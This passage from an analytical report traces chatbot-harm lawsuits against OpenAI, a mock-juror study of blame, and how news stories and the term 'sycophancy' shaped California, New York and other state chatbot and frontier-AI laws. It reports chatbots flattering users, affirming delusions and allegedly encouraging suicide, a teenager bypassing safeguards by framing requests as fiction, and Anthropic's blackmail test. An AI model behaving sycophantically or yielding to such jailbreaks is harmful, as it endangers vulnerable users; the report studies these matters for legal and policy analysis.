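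The lawyers had proposed calling the proceeding "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", but the court named it "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" in its order. The cases involved the same product and defendants, which was enough to justify coordinating them, whatever doctors might call the harm.

Coordination also slowed *Raine*, because the order paused most activity until the courts assigned a judge. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side and warned them to cooperate. The appointments decided nothing about sycophancy.

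### The suits of 2026

The newer suits cover a wider range of harm, including harm to someone other than the person the chatbot allegedly flattered. In April a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that GPT-4o had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and put her in danger from him. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) opens with the allegation that OpenAI designed the model "to never say no". It also includes a claim of negligent entrustment, the theory used against someone who lends a car to a driver known to be dangerous.

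After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself, her estate sued in state court, and his estate sued in federal court on the theory that ChatGPT drove him to kill her. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) records an April 2026 ruling that the federal case could proceed alongside the state case. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

Paul Hebert, who wrote a book on dependency, sued in May. Tech Observer reports his allegation that OpenAI failed to respond to four suicide notifications in 2025, and contrasts his suit with the coordinated cases that mainly concern psychosis. In June Kristie Carrier sued over the death of Alice Carrier. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) again pairs defective design with failure to warn, which suggests the approach in *Raine* has become a template.

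On October 14th, eight state attorneys general announced separate suits accusing OpenAI of various kinds of illegal conduct. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta. The eight suits shared lawyers and long identical passages, so they are poor evidence that the states reached the same view independently.

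Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits, which it expected to join the coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT convinced him in philosophical conversations that life was suffering. The plaintiffs in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege "AI-induced psychosis". Philosophers have criticised that phrase for assuming a cause, but plaintiffs use it for that reason, because they have to prove a cause.

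### Jailbreaks as a defence

OpenAI also blames Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT. According to the Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company contends he tricked the chatbot by pretending his questions were about a character. If he did, this was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense of the term.

The Raines can reply that Adam was following ChatGPT's own suggestion, so he hardly circumvented its safeguards. The *New York Times* reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had given him the idea by telling him that it could provide information about suicide for fiction.

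They can also reply that the law requires companies to design for misuse they can foresee. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and if it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Presenting a dangerous request as fiction is one of the best-known ways to jailbreak a chatbot, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that it was extraordinary.

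OpenAI could still argue that its design was reasonable. No safeguard stops every determined user, and a chatbot that refused all fiction about suicide would fail novelists and perhaps some people who write about their own distress. But because that argument is about the design's risks and benefits, OpenAI would be conceding that the court should examine the design as well as the user's conduct.

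OpenAI admitted in a post that its safeguards weaken in long conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). If they do, a user can get past them without any trick. But OpenAI made this admission on the day the Raines sued, so by itself it does not show what the company knew in April. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death* describes the family's amended complaint, which alleges that OpenAI twice relaxed its restrictions on discussing self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI itself had weakened the safeguards.

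Foreseeability works differently when a user harms someone else. A woman sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. In Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Jane Doe sued on 9 April, and her case may depend on when OpenAI learned of the danger. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the company suspended the man's account on 8 April, the day it says it first heard of the situation.

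### An experiment with mock jurors

Even if misuse is not a complete defence, jurors can assign part of the fault to the user. They may also want to blame the AI system, which cannot be a defendant. In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested where that blame goes. They recruited 199 Americans online and registered their plans in advance. Each person judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data.

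Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the first round, 69 (36%) of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks in both cases gave the AI some fault in at least one case.

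Three participants had divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in exactly the same way, and then revised it differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

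Participant A moved all the AI's fault to the company. Participant B enlarged every share in proportion, using in effect the formula

new share = old share × 100 ÷ (100 − AI's share)

so the company's 40% became 40 × 100 ÷ 85, or 47%. Participant C gave the victim and the user more than their proportional shares, and the company ended up with less fault than before.

Nguyen and colleagues call the movement of fault to the victim or user "blame leakage". If the company should absorb everything, as with participant A, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73%. If fault should instead be rescaled proportionally, it occurred in 26 of 95, or 27%. The lower figure better shows whether people shifted blame towards individuals, because the higher one also includes people who, like participant B, kept everyone's relative fault the same.

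Even the lower figure may be too high. Every participant learned that the AI could not bear fault, so there was no comparison group that answered twice without learning this. People rarely repeat such percentages exactly, and a change of one or two points could count as leakage. The participants also worked alone from short descriptions, while real jurors hear lawyers and debate with one another.

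None of the four cases involved suicide. The problem could be worse in suicide cases, because the user and the victim are usually the same person, so any fault that jurors shift to the user reduces what the family can recover. In a state such as California, which lowers damages by the victim's share of fault, shifting 15 percentage points from the company to the user would cut a $1 million award by $150,000.

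The experiment did not vary the name of the failure, so it cannot show whether the word "jailbreak" increases the user's share of the fault. It also offers little support for the idea that people blame an AI because they think of it as a person, since the fault participants assigned to the AI was at most weakly related to how much agency or feeling they attributed to such systems.

A third round tested whether people change their findings when they know how those findings affect payment. Some legal rules have a threshold, such as one under which a victim gets nothing if half the fault is theirs. Participants who learned such a rule and saw the payments on a calculator crossed its threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not learned it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose letting a victim collect the full award from any careless company or user. This would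 help when blame shifts to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to the victim.

### Transcripts and new plaintiffs

Lawsuits and news coverage may each lead to more of the other. A complaint quotes the chats, reporters quote the complaint, and readers who recognise their own experience may then find a lawyer. The evidence is good for the first half of this process, in which lawsuits lead to coverage. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, quoted directly from months of his conversations in their complaint. Lawsuits appear in well over half of the articles in Chung and colleagues' study.

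Christian Faith Madison's family sued in June 2026, and AL.com, a local news site, first reported the suit in July. *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman Who Walked Into Traffic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) then linked to the complaint and quoted the chats in it. The article's headline on social media begins with "You Are Not Delusional", which ChatGPT allegedly told Madison.

A lawsuit can also give plaintiffs chat logs they never had. In Jane Doe's case, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's conversations. People also can't count on keeping their own chats out of a case. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, meaning they lack the legal protection given to conversations with a lawyer.

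Plaintiffs' lawyers choose the passages that reach reporters, which is why OpenAI asks the court to read Adam Raine's whole chat history. But a lawsuit forces a company to respond, which news coverage seldom does. Richards and colleagues examined the 962 events in the AI Incident Database and found that only 48 had a tagged public response, although editors had begun looking for responses only in 2023.

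The second half of the loop, in which coverage brings in new plaintiffs, is mostly conjecture. The number of suits did grow. *Raine*, filed in August 2025, was the first of its kind against OpenAI. Seven more followed in November, and Harrison Dupré counted more than two dozen by July 2026. In their petition, the lawyers mentioned "dozens of other potential claimants". Some plaintiffs had been in the news before they sued. The *Wall Street Journal* wrote about Jacob Irwin in July 2025 and the *New York Times* about Allan Brooks in August, and both men sued that November.

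Other causes could explain the growth just as well. More people were using ChatGPT, and one group of law firms filed all seven November suits on the same day. Two of those firms had been investigating chatbot harm since July 2024, before the first widely read stories about chatbot delusions. Irwin and Brooks may have told reporters their stories because they were already angry enough to sue. Law firms presumably know when and why each client first called, but they rarely publish this information.

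## How news stories and their vocabulary enter laws

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, and the *New York Times* and the Associated Press reported her allegations the same week. Less than six months later, the staff of a California legislative committee copied long passages from both stories into their analysis of a bill on chatbots.

Staff write analyses like this one to explain a bill to the legislators who will vote on it. The analyses are good evidence of how news reaches the law because they cite their sources in footnotes. A reader can trace a story or a word to its origin, match it to a provision, and check whether that provision was still in the bill when the governor signed it.

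### The news stories behind SB 243

SB 243, by the state senator Steve Padilla, set rules for companion chatbots, which it defined as AI systems that respond in a humanlike way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) is the staff analysis for the hearing on 8 April 2025.

As evidence of harm, the staff quoted the Associated Press and the *New York Times* on Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, and the *Washington Post* on J.F., a 17-year-old with autism. J.F. had begun cutting himself and had lost 20 pounds while using Character.AI's chatbots. One chatbot had brought up self-harm as a way to cope, and another had suggested that his parents did not deserve children. The staff also used an NPR report on a lawsuit, but only to describe the product. Padilla wrote that the Florida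 death had made it "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children".

These stories all reported on lawsuits, so the staff could have quoted the complaints instead. The press may only have put what was already in court records into a more convenient form.

The table matches the reported harms to the bill. The last column is based on the summary of the enacted law in *Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a later bill.

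| Harm in the news stories | The bill in April 2025 | The law signed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A boy told a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts | A protocol that refers such users to a crisis service | Kept |
| A chatbot raised self-harm with J.F. | An annual count of how often chatbots brought up suicide | The protocol must also aim to stop chatbots producing self-harm content |
| Both boys withdrew from their normal lives | No unpredictable rewards, and no encouragement to use the chatbot more | Dropped |
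| A chatbot professed love for its user | A reminder to every user, every three hours, that it is not human | The three-hour reminder is only for users known to be minors |
| A 14-year-old had sexualised conversations | Nothing | Reasonable measures against showing known minors sexual images or telling them to have sex |
| Chatbots set J.F. against his parents | Nothing | Nothing |

The crisis protocol matches the news stories most closely, and revision improved it. The April version covered only what a user wrote, although in J.F.'s case a chatbot had raised the subject. The final version also covers what the chatbot writes.

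The rule on sexual content fits Setzer's case less well, because his conversations were in writing and the law restricts sexual images and direct encouragement to have sex. The romantic roleplay that the committee had read about in April may still be legal. Padilla's next bill, SB 300, proposed a broader rule, and the staff cited Reuters's story about Meta's chatbots to support it.

Legislators also dropped two large provisions that were still in the bill in July. One was the ban on encouraging more use, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had called an unconstitutional limit on speech. The other required regular outside audits.

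The provisions on suicide therefore survived, while the main provision on compulsive use did not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already directed suicidal users to crisis services, so the protocol required little change from them, whereas a rule against encouraging use would have affected how they make money. This is a simpler explanation than the bias towards deaths in news coverage, although the outcome matches that bias too.

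### How California's legislature used "sycophancy"

The word "sycophancy" appeared in the April analysis about two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made the word famous. The staff had found it in an August 2024 essay in *MIT Technology Review* by the researchers Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn. In the essay, sycophancy means that an AI system has no personality of its own and reflects "whatever users believe it to be", so a user who thinks a chatbot is caring will get a caring chatbot. Researchers usually use the word to mean that an AI system agrees with what the user thinks about the world.

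The word thus reached the legislature through a magazine, but researchers had put it there. The GPT-4o episode cannot explain its first appearance.

The episode helps to explain why sycophancy is prominent in *Companion chatbots* (2025), a paper by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 8 July. The paper describes sycophancy as the chief concern about chatbots and gives it its own section. It cites CNN on OpenAI's withdrawal of the update and quotes a Futurism story about a woman with schizophrenia who had stopped taking her medication after ChatGPT, according to her sister, told her she was not schizophrenic.

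Some of their evidence came from research, including an experiment in which a chatbot told Pedro, a taxi driver trying to give up methamphetamine, to take a small amount to get through the week. A different committee wrote this analysis, so part of the new emphasis may reflect that committee's interests.

The bill's main rules barely changed between the two hearings, but the staff used sycophancy to answer an objection. Trade groups wanted the bill to exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, arguing that users are less likely to mistake these for people. The staff replied that people do form attachments to such chatbots, citing a *New York Times* profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT. They added that these chatbots are sycophantic too, and that sycophancy can worsen suicidal thoughts.

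The definition stayed broad, and the trade group TechNet was still complaining in 2026 that it covered general-purpose systems. The word therefore probably helped determine which products the law covers, though the law has no rule against sycophancy.

### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) describes the letter as a response to deaths, self-harm and violence. The Attorneys General (2025) asked the companies to commit to 16 demands by 16 January.

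The letter defines both of its terms in footnotes. A sycophantic model is one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", which it may do by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate its answers. The results include flattery, excessive agreement, validated doubts and impulsive actions. This definition is much broader than that of Shapira and colleagues, who define sycophancy as agreement with a false view. Under the letter's definition, a chatbot that stokes someone's justified anger at a landlord could be sycophantic.

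The second half of that definition closely follows OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, which the attorneys general cite, and keeps the company's phrase "in ways that were not intended". That phrase is odd for law enforcement officials to copy, since a company that reinforced people's anger on purpose would be more to blame.

A delusional output is one "either false or likely to mislead the user", and the category "includes anthropomorphic outputs", which present the chatbot as humanlike. The definition doesn't require anyone to be deluded, so it covers every hallucination, including a wrong train time, and arguably also a polite "I'm happy to help". Researchers would treat a false statement and a humanlike persona as separate faults. The name suggests a third fault, reinforcing a user's delusions, which many of the cases in the letter involve.

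Merging these faults matters because the letter explains only one of them. Like OpenAI, the attorneys general blame sycophancy on the weight that training gives to users' ratings, but changing that weight would not stop a model from inventing facts.

Some of the demands are also hard to apply to such a broad category. One would have companies publicise the changes they make to training data and testing when they detect sycophantic and delusional outputs. Taken literally, this would include a chatbot giving the wrong train time. Other demands avoid the problem because they cover only outputs that are "potentially harmful" or dangerous.

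The facts came mostly from the press. The letter lists nine kinds of harm, each with at least one source.

| Harm listed in the letter | Source cited |
|---|---|
| Death of a 76-year-old man from New Jersey | Reuters |
| Death of a 35-year-old man from Florida | WPTV, a local television station |
| Murder-suicide in Connecticut | ABC7, a local television station |
| Suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida | The court's order in *Garcia* |
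| Suicide of a 16-year-old in California | NPR |
| Domestic violence | *New York Times* |
| Poisoning | A medical journal |
| Hospitalisation for psychosis | *Wall Street Journal* |
| Other "delusional spirals" | *New York Times* and *Psychology Today* |

Seven of the nine rely on news outlets or magazines. The letter also quotes seven lines that chatbots wrote to users, including one assuring a person that "crazy people" do not ask whether they are crazy. The footnote numbers for these lines appear to be off by two, and the corrected numbers all lead to news stories.

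The letter's section on children relies less on reporters. Eight of its ten examples come from a report by ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group. Elsewhere in the letter, one link contains a tag that ChatGPT adds to links it provides, so someone involved in the drafting apparently used ChatGPT, one of the products the letter discusses.

This is strong evidence that reporters supplied the letter's cases, but much weaker evidence that their reporting prompted the letter. Many of the offices had received similar complaints directly from the public, and 44 attorneys general had already written to AI companies in August. The attorneys general took most of their definition of sycophancy from OpenAI and research. The press is more likely to have influenced their use of "delusional", since their sources include an article with "AI Psychosis" in its title.

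### A definition of "excessively sycophantic"

In 2026 Padilla tried to regulate sycophancy itself. SB 1119 would have required companies to take measures to prevent chatbots from giving children "excessively sycophantic" responses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) sets out the version of 25 June, which defined the term in two steps:

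1. A response is sycophantic if it is "validating of a user's preferences or desires" and its main purpose or effect is to increase engagement.
2. It is excessively so if it is likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decisions or choices.

The second step comes from California's privacy law, which uses the same test for "dark patterns" (interfaces that manipulate people). The attorneys general had also called sycophantic outputs dark patterns. The committee's staff quoted that sentence from their letter, reprinted all 16 of its demands and marked those the bill would address. The letter clearly influenced how the staff presented the bill, and through it they relied indirectly on the news stories it cited.

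The staff treated hallucination and sycophancy, which the letter had combined, as separate faults. They used the paper by Kalai and colleagues to explain hallucination, and they described sycophancy as a problem that arises later in training. They cited a 2026 study in *Science*, in which AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Participants also trusted the sycophantic systems more, which gives companies a reason not to fix the fault.

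Another part of the analysis has the heading "Chatbot psychosis", in quotation marks, and draws on a *Wall Street Journal* article about psychiatrists' patients. Legislators read the news term in the analysis, but the bill's own provisions use neither it nor "AI psychosis". The staff also took cases from outside the news. For two of the deaths on their list, they cited a press release about lawsuits against OpenAI, issued by the groups bringing them.

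Business groups objected that "sycophantic" is pejorative and subjectively defined, and asked for a list of specific banned acts. An association of start-ups thought the rule was too vague to obey and might be unconstitutional. The staff suggested that Padilla clarify it.

The definition also omitted beliefs, though it covered preferences and desires. If a chatbot agreed with a teenager who feared that his neighbours were spying on him, it would be validating something he believed but did not want to be true, so a company could argue that the rule did not apply.

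In September 2026 Newsom signed legislation requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). California had dropped a form of this audit requirement from SB 243 a year earlier.

### New York's ban on flattery

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to minors. One is to "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", though the law doesn't define "flattery" or "sycophancy".

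The first draft, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), was narrower. Introduced on 27 January, it banned outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". The New York State Assembly's *A. 10379--A* (2026) still had this condition on 3 March, but the New York State Senate's next version, *S. 9051--A* (2026), did not.

The same revision that widened the ban on flattery removed the right of injured people to sue, leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. It also removed a presumption that a chatbot which encouraged self-harm had contributed to the harm. Legislators also dropped a rule against chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me". The final version removed "substantial physical harm to others" from the list of things a chatbot may not promote, even though J.F.'s case had been about violence as well as self-harm.

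Common Sense Media's fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), updated on 19 May, describes a ban on putting validation or engagement ahead of safety. It lists enforcement only by the attorney general, so it seems to combine the new enforcement rules with the old, narrower wording.

The office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, is a likelier source for the word "sycophancy" in the law than any newspaper. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* credits James's office and Common Sense Media with helping to write the law, and New York had joined the December letter seven weeks before Gonzalez introduced the bill. Common Sense Media could also have supplied the word. The law includes neither of the letter's definitions.

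Publicity about individual cases had a more visible influence. The fact sheet directs New York legislators to the stories of four young people, including Setzer and Adam Raine. It also lists seven lawsuits as "AI Delusional Disorder" cases, the label used in the plaintiffs' petition.

The bill's sponsors and the governor also justified it with cases:

- The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* points to settlements by Character.AI and Google.
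- Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, cited Raine's death, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports.
- Hochul referred to "too many tragic incidents", according to Gioino (2026), in *As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action*.

These statements all referred to deaths or lawsuits rather than to particular articles. Lawyers and bereaved parents could have told legislators in Albany about the same cases, so the statements do not show how much the news coverage contributed.

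When the law passed, news reports dropped "sycophancy", the technical word that legislators had adopted. ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the law bans messages that use "flattery", and the headline on Gioino's article in Fortune said Hochul was stopping bots from "cozying up to kids". Both are easier to understand, and "flattery" does appear in the statute.

### Three replies to a teenager

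Suppose a chatbot sends these replies to three users under 18 in New York.

1. A girl who has just answered every practice question correctly says she is nervous about tomorrow's chemistry test. The chatbot tells her that she knows the material.
2. A boy pastes in a muddled essay and asks whether it is any good. The chatbot calls it brilliant.
3. A boy writes that his neighbours are using their porch lights to signal about him. The chatbot tells him to trust his instincts because he is right.

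| Definition | Encouragement | False praise | Affirmed delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues: agreement with a false view the user has signalled | No | No, because he gave no view | Yes |
| Attorneys General, "sycophantic" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attorneys General, "delusional" | No | Yes, because it misleads him | Yes |
| SB 1119 in June 2026, "excessively sycophantic" | No | Probably not | Doubtful, because a fear is not a desire |
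| New York, first draft | No | Probably not, because he is in no danger | Yes |
| New York, as signed | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

New York's final wording deals well with the third reply and covers the second without requiring proof of harm. Covering the second is defensible, because a boy who believes his muddled essay is brilliant will not revise it. But the final wording puts a reply that might lower his grade under the same ban as one that might worsen an illness, while the first draft distinguished between them.

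The first reply is probably legal because it is true, and flattery usually means insincere or excessive praise. It could become illegal if the chatbot added that it was proud of her, because the law separately bans suggesting that a chatbot has human emotions. Reminding her that she had worried about her last test too might break a rule against using personal information from an earlier session. To be safe, a company may remove the warmth along with the flattery.

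Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A technology trade group had raised a similar objection in *Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026) before the bill became law.

The attorney general can ask for up to $25,000 per violation, but the law does not specify whether each message counts as a separate violation. If each one does, a company could face up to $1 million in penalties for 40 flattering messages. A court can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data.

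The ban covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, whether or not it is sold as a companion. There are exceptions for customer service, narrow research or technical tools, and internal business use. A company may offer the banned features only to users it has verified are 18 or over, so an adult in New York who refuses an age check should also get a version that doesn't flatter them.

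The attorney general can issue regulations, which could supply the missing definition by adapting the researchers' test for sycophancy. A tester would submit one weak essay many times, half the time as the user's own work and half the time as a stranger's, and ask for a mark out of ten. Then

flattery = average mark for "my essay" − average mark for "a stranger's essay"

If the averages were 8 and 6, the chatbot would be inflating the user's mark by two points. A regulation could set a maximum gap. Comparing the averages would not detect a model that praises everyone's essays equally, so a tester would also need teachers' marks for comparison.

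The law could still fail in court. A restriction on speech is usually "content based" if officials have to read a message to decide whether it breaks the rule, and courts uphold few such restrictions. Officials can't identify flattery without reading it. But the California Assembly committee's staff argued in 2026 that the First Amendment protects people, and that a model's output is often too remote from any human's intended message to count as that person's speech. No authoritative ruling has settled the question.

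New York's list is vague, but it separates faults more clearly than the attorneys general's letter did. It has separate rules on claiming to be human, flattery, stored personal information, encouraging self-harm and discouraging users from seeking help. It covers deception about what the chatbot is but has no general rule against other false statements. If a chatbot invented a police programme that used porch lights as signals, as in the earlier example of the night guard, the law would not apply unless the chatbot also did something on the list.

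### What the other state laws regulate

New York is unusual in naming sycophancy. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare the twelve state laws on companion chatbots that existed in September 2026. They include an earlier New York law, because Governor Hochul had not yet signed the ban on flattery.

| Requirement | Laws | States |
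|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI system | 12 | All |
| Have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | 12 | All |
| Give minors extra protection | 10 | All but New York and Rhode Island |
| Take further steps for repeated or severe signs of crisis | 3 | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
| Estimate users' ages | 2 | Colorado, Georgia |
| Withhold from minors any chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms | 1 | Connecticut |

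Tobey and colleagues mention no rule on sycophancy or flattery in any of the twelve laws. Some of the laws may still restrict it under another name, because ten of them give minors extra protections, which generally include measures against manipulation and emotional dependence. California's law is one of the ten, but the state dropped its engagement clause, so at most nine can contain a rule against manipulative engagement.

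Connecticut regulates a product according to what it can foreseeably do, whereas most of the other laws require reasonable measures against particular outputs. A California bill, AB 1064, took a similar approach, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors using chatbots.

All twelve laws therefore rely on disclosure and crisis protocols. The protocols respond directly to the suicides in the news. The case for disclosure is much weaker, because few of the best-known stories depend on a user believing that a person was typing. In its 2026 analysis, the California Assembly committee quoted research finding that many users know a companion chatbot is not a person and become attached to it anyway. Reminding these users every three hours that the chatbot is artificial would not correct a false belief about something else, such as their neighbours.

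Disclosure rules may be popular because they are simple to write and check. An inspector can see whether a notice appeared, but deciding whether a compliment was flattery takes judgment. Legislators also had a model to copy, because California passed a disclosure law for some bots in 2018.

### The Federal Trade Commission and "safety incidents"

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has used a broader term than any of these states. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission had confirmed demanding information from both companies over possible violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

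October's stories about Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police could have affected the commission's later requests, but they cannot have started the inquiry, which began in the summer. The commission is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, and the attorneys general relied on similar state laws in their letter.

"Safety incidents" could include a suicide, a false tip to the police or an attack by an AI agent on another company's computers. That breadth is useful in an investigation because officials can request records before they know what fault they will find. An order against a company would need to state more precisely what the company had to change.

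## Other explanations for the same laws

News stories supplied many of the cases behind the chatbot laws, but legislators have also passed AI laws without a famous victim like Sewell Setzer. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to the largest AI developers and deal mainly with disasters that had not happened when the laws passed.

### Three laws about catastrophe

The California and New York laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and report serious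 incidents to the state.

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence and asked a group of experts for a report. When Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025, it was largely about protecting whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The experts reported in June, and by 8 July the bill also required safety plans and incident reports.

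The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which committee staff wrote for a July hearing, explains where the bill's provisions came from. The staff's September analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), lists what legislators had since changed "to address opposition concerns".

| Provision in July, with the committee's amendments | Source the staff named | The bill in September |
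|---|---|---|
| Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | SB 1047 used the same threshold | Kept |
| Covers only developers with more than $100 million in revenue | A proposal by Anthropic | Main duties start at $500 million |
| Developers disclose the capability levels that call for precautions | Google and OpenAI documents, quoted in the experts' report | Kept in a simpler form |
| Developers report critical incidents within 15 days | The experts' report, which recommended a reporting system | Kept, but some incidents count only if they cause harm |
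| Independent audits from 2030 | The experts' report and the RAISE Act | Dropped |

None of these sources is a news story. The staff cited the press elsewhere in the July analysis, including the *Washington Post* on robocalls that imitated President Biden and NBC News on bots that posed as real people on Reddit, but those stories were about manipulation, which the bill does not regulate. The staff also mentioned hallucination and sycophancy, which the bill does not regulate either. For biological weapons, they relied on a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour.

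The most likely example of media influence is Anthropic's blackmail test, which had been in the headlines since May. The staff described the test, and extortion is one of the crimes in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. However, the staff cited Anthropic's system card rather than a news story, and they did not link the test to the word "extortion". Under the bill, companies also do not have to report deception that occurs in a test designed to produce it, a distinction that many headlines had left out.

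The staff also changed their account of the test. In July they wrote that the model "blackmailed the engineer", and in September that it had "indicated an intent" to do so. The new wording is more careful, but the staff did not tell legislators in either version that the engineer was fictional.

The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act relied on similar material. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) cited a review by a panel of experts (the International AI Safety Report) and OpenAI's statement that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. It linked to one *New York Times* story, about surveillance in China. In *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), the sponsors again gave expert warnings as the reason for the law.

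The wording of the law came largely from California. An amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original text and replaced it with definitions that match SB 53's almost word for word, including the exception for deception during tests. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, the same cut that California had made. New York still required faster incident reports, within 72 hours, and created an office to enforce the law.

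In Illinois, the bill's sponsor did point to real events. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes Representative Daniel Didech, who said there had already been an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a water utility with the help of AI. Such events may have made legislators more willing to vote for the bill, but they don't explain its design. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. The main addition was a yearly independent audit, which California had dropped.

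Because the states copied one another, the three laws are closer to one case than to three independent ones. They show that expert reports, company documents and an earlier bill can be enough to produce a law, which agrees with the experiment in which expert information engaged state legislators about as well as stories did. Coverage may still have had an effect, because the fame of ChatGPT and the public fight over SB 1047 may have made the subject worth a legislator's time, and citations would not reveal that kind of influence.

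### Google and the terms of chatbot bills

The frontier laws also matched what companies were already doing. Wiener's office said on the California State Senate website that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", and New York's legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks. A company that already has a framework has less to lose from a law requiring one, and may gain if its competitors have to write one too. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several trade groups opposed it or asked for changes. According to a CalMatters transcript, Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told legislators that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders.

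Companies had more to fear from chatbot bills, which regulate products that millions of people use every day. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with a law Oregon had just passed. The bills had much the same structure as Oregon's law but differed in three ways.

| Change from Oregon's law | Where it appeared | Likely effect |
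|---|---|---|
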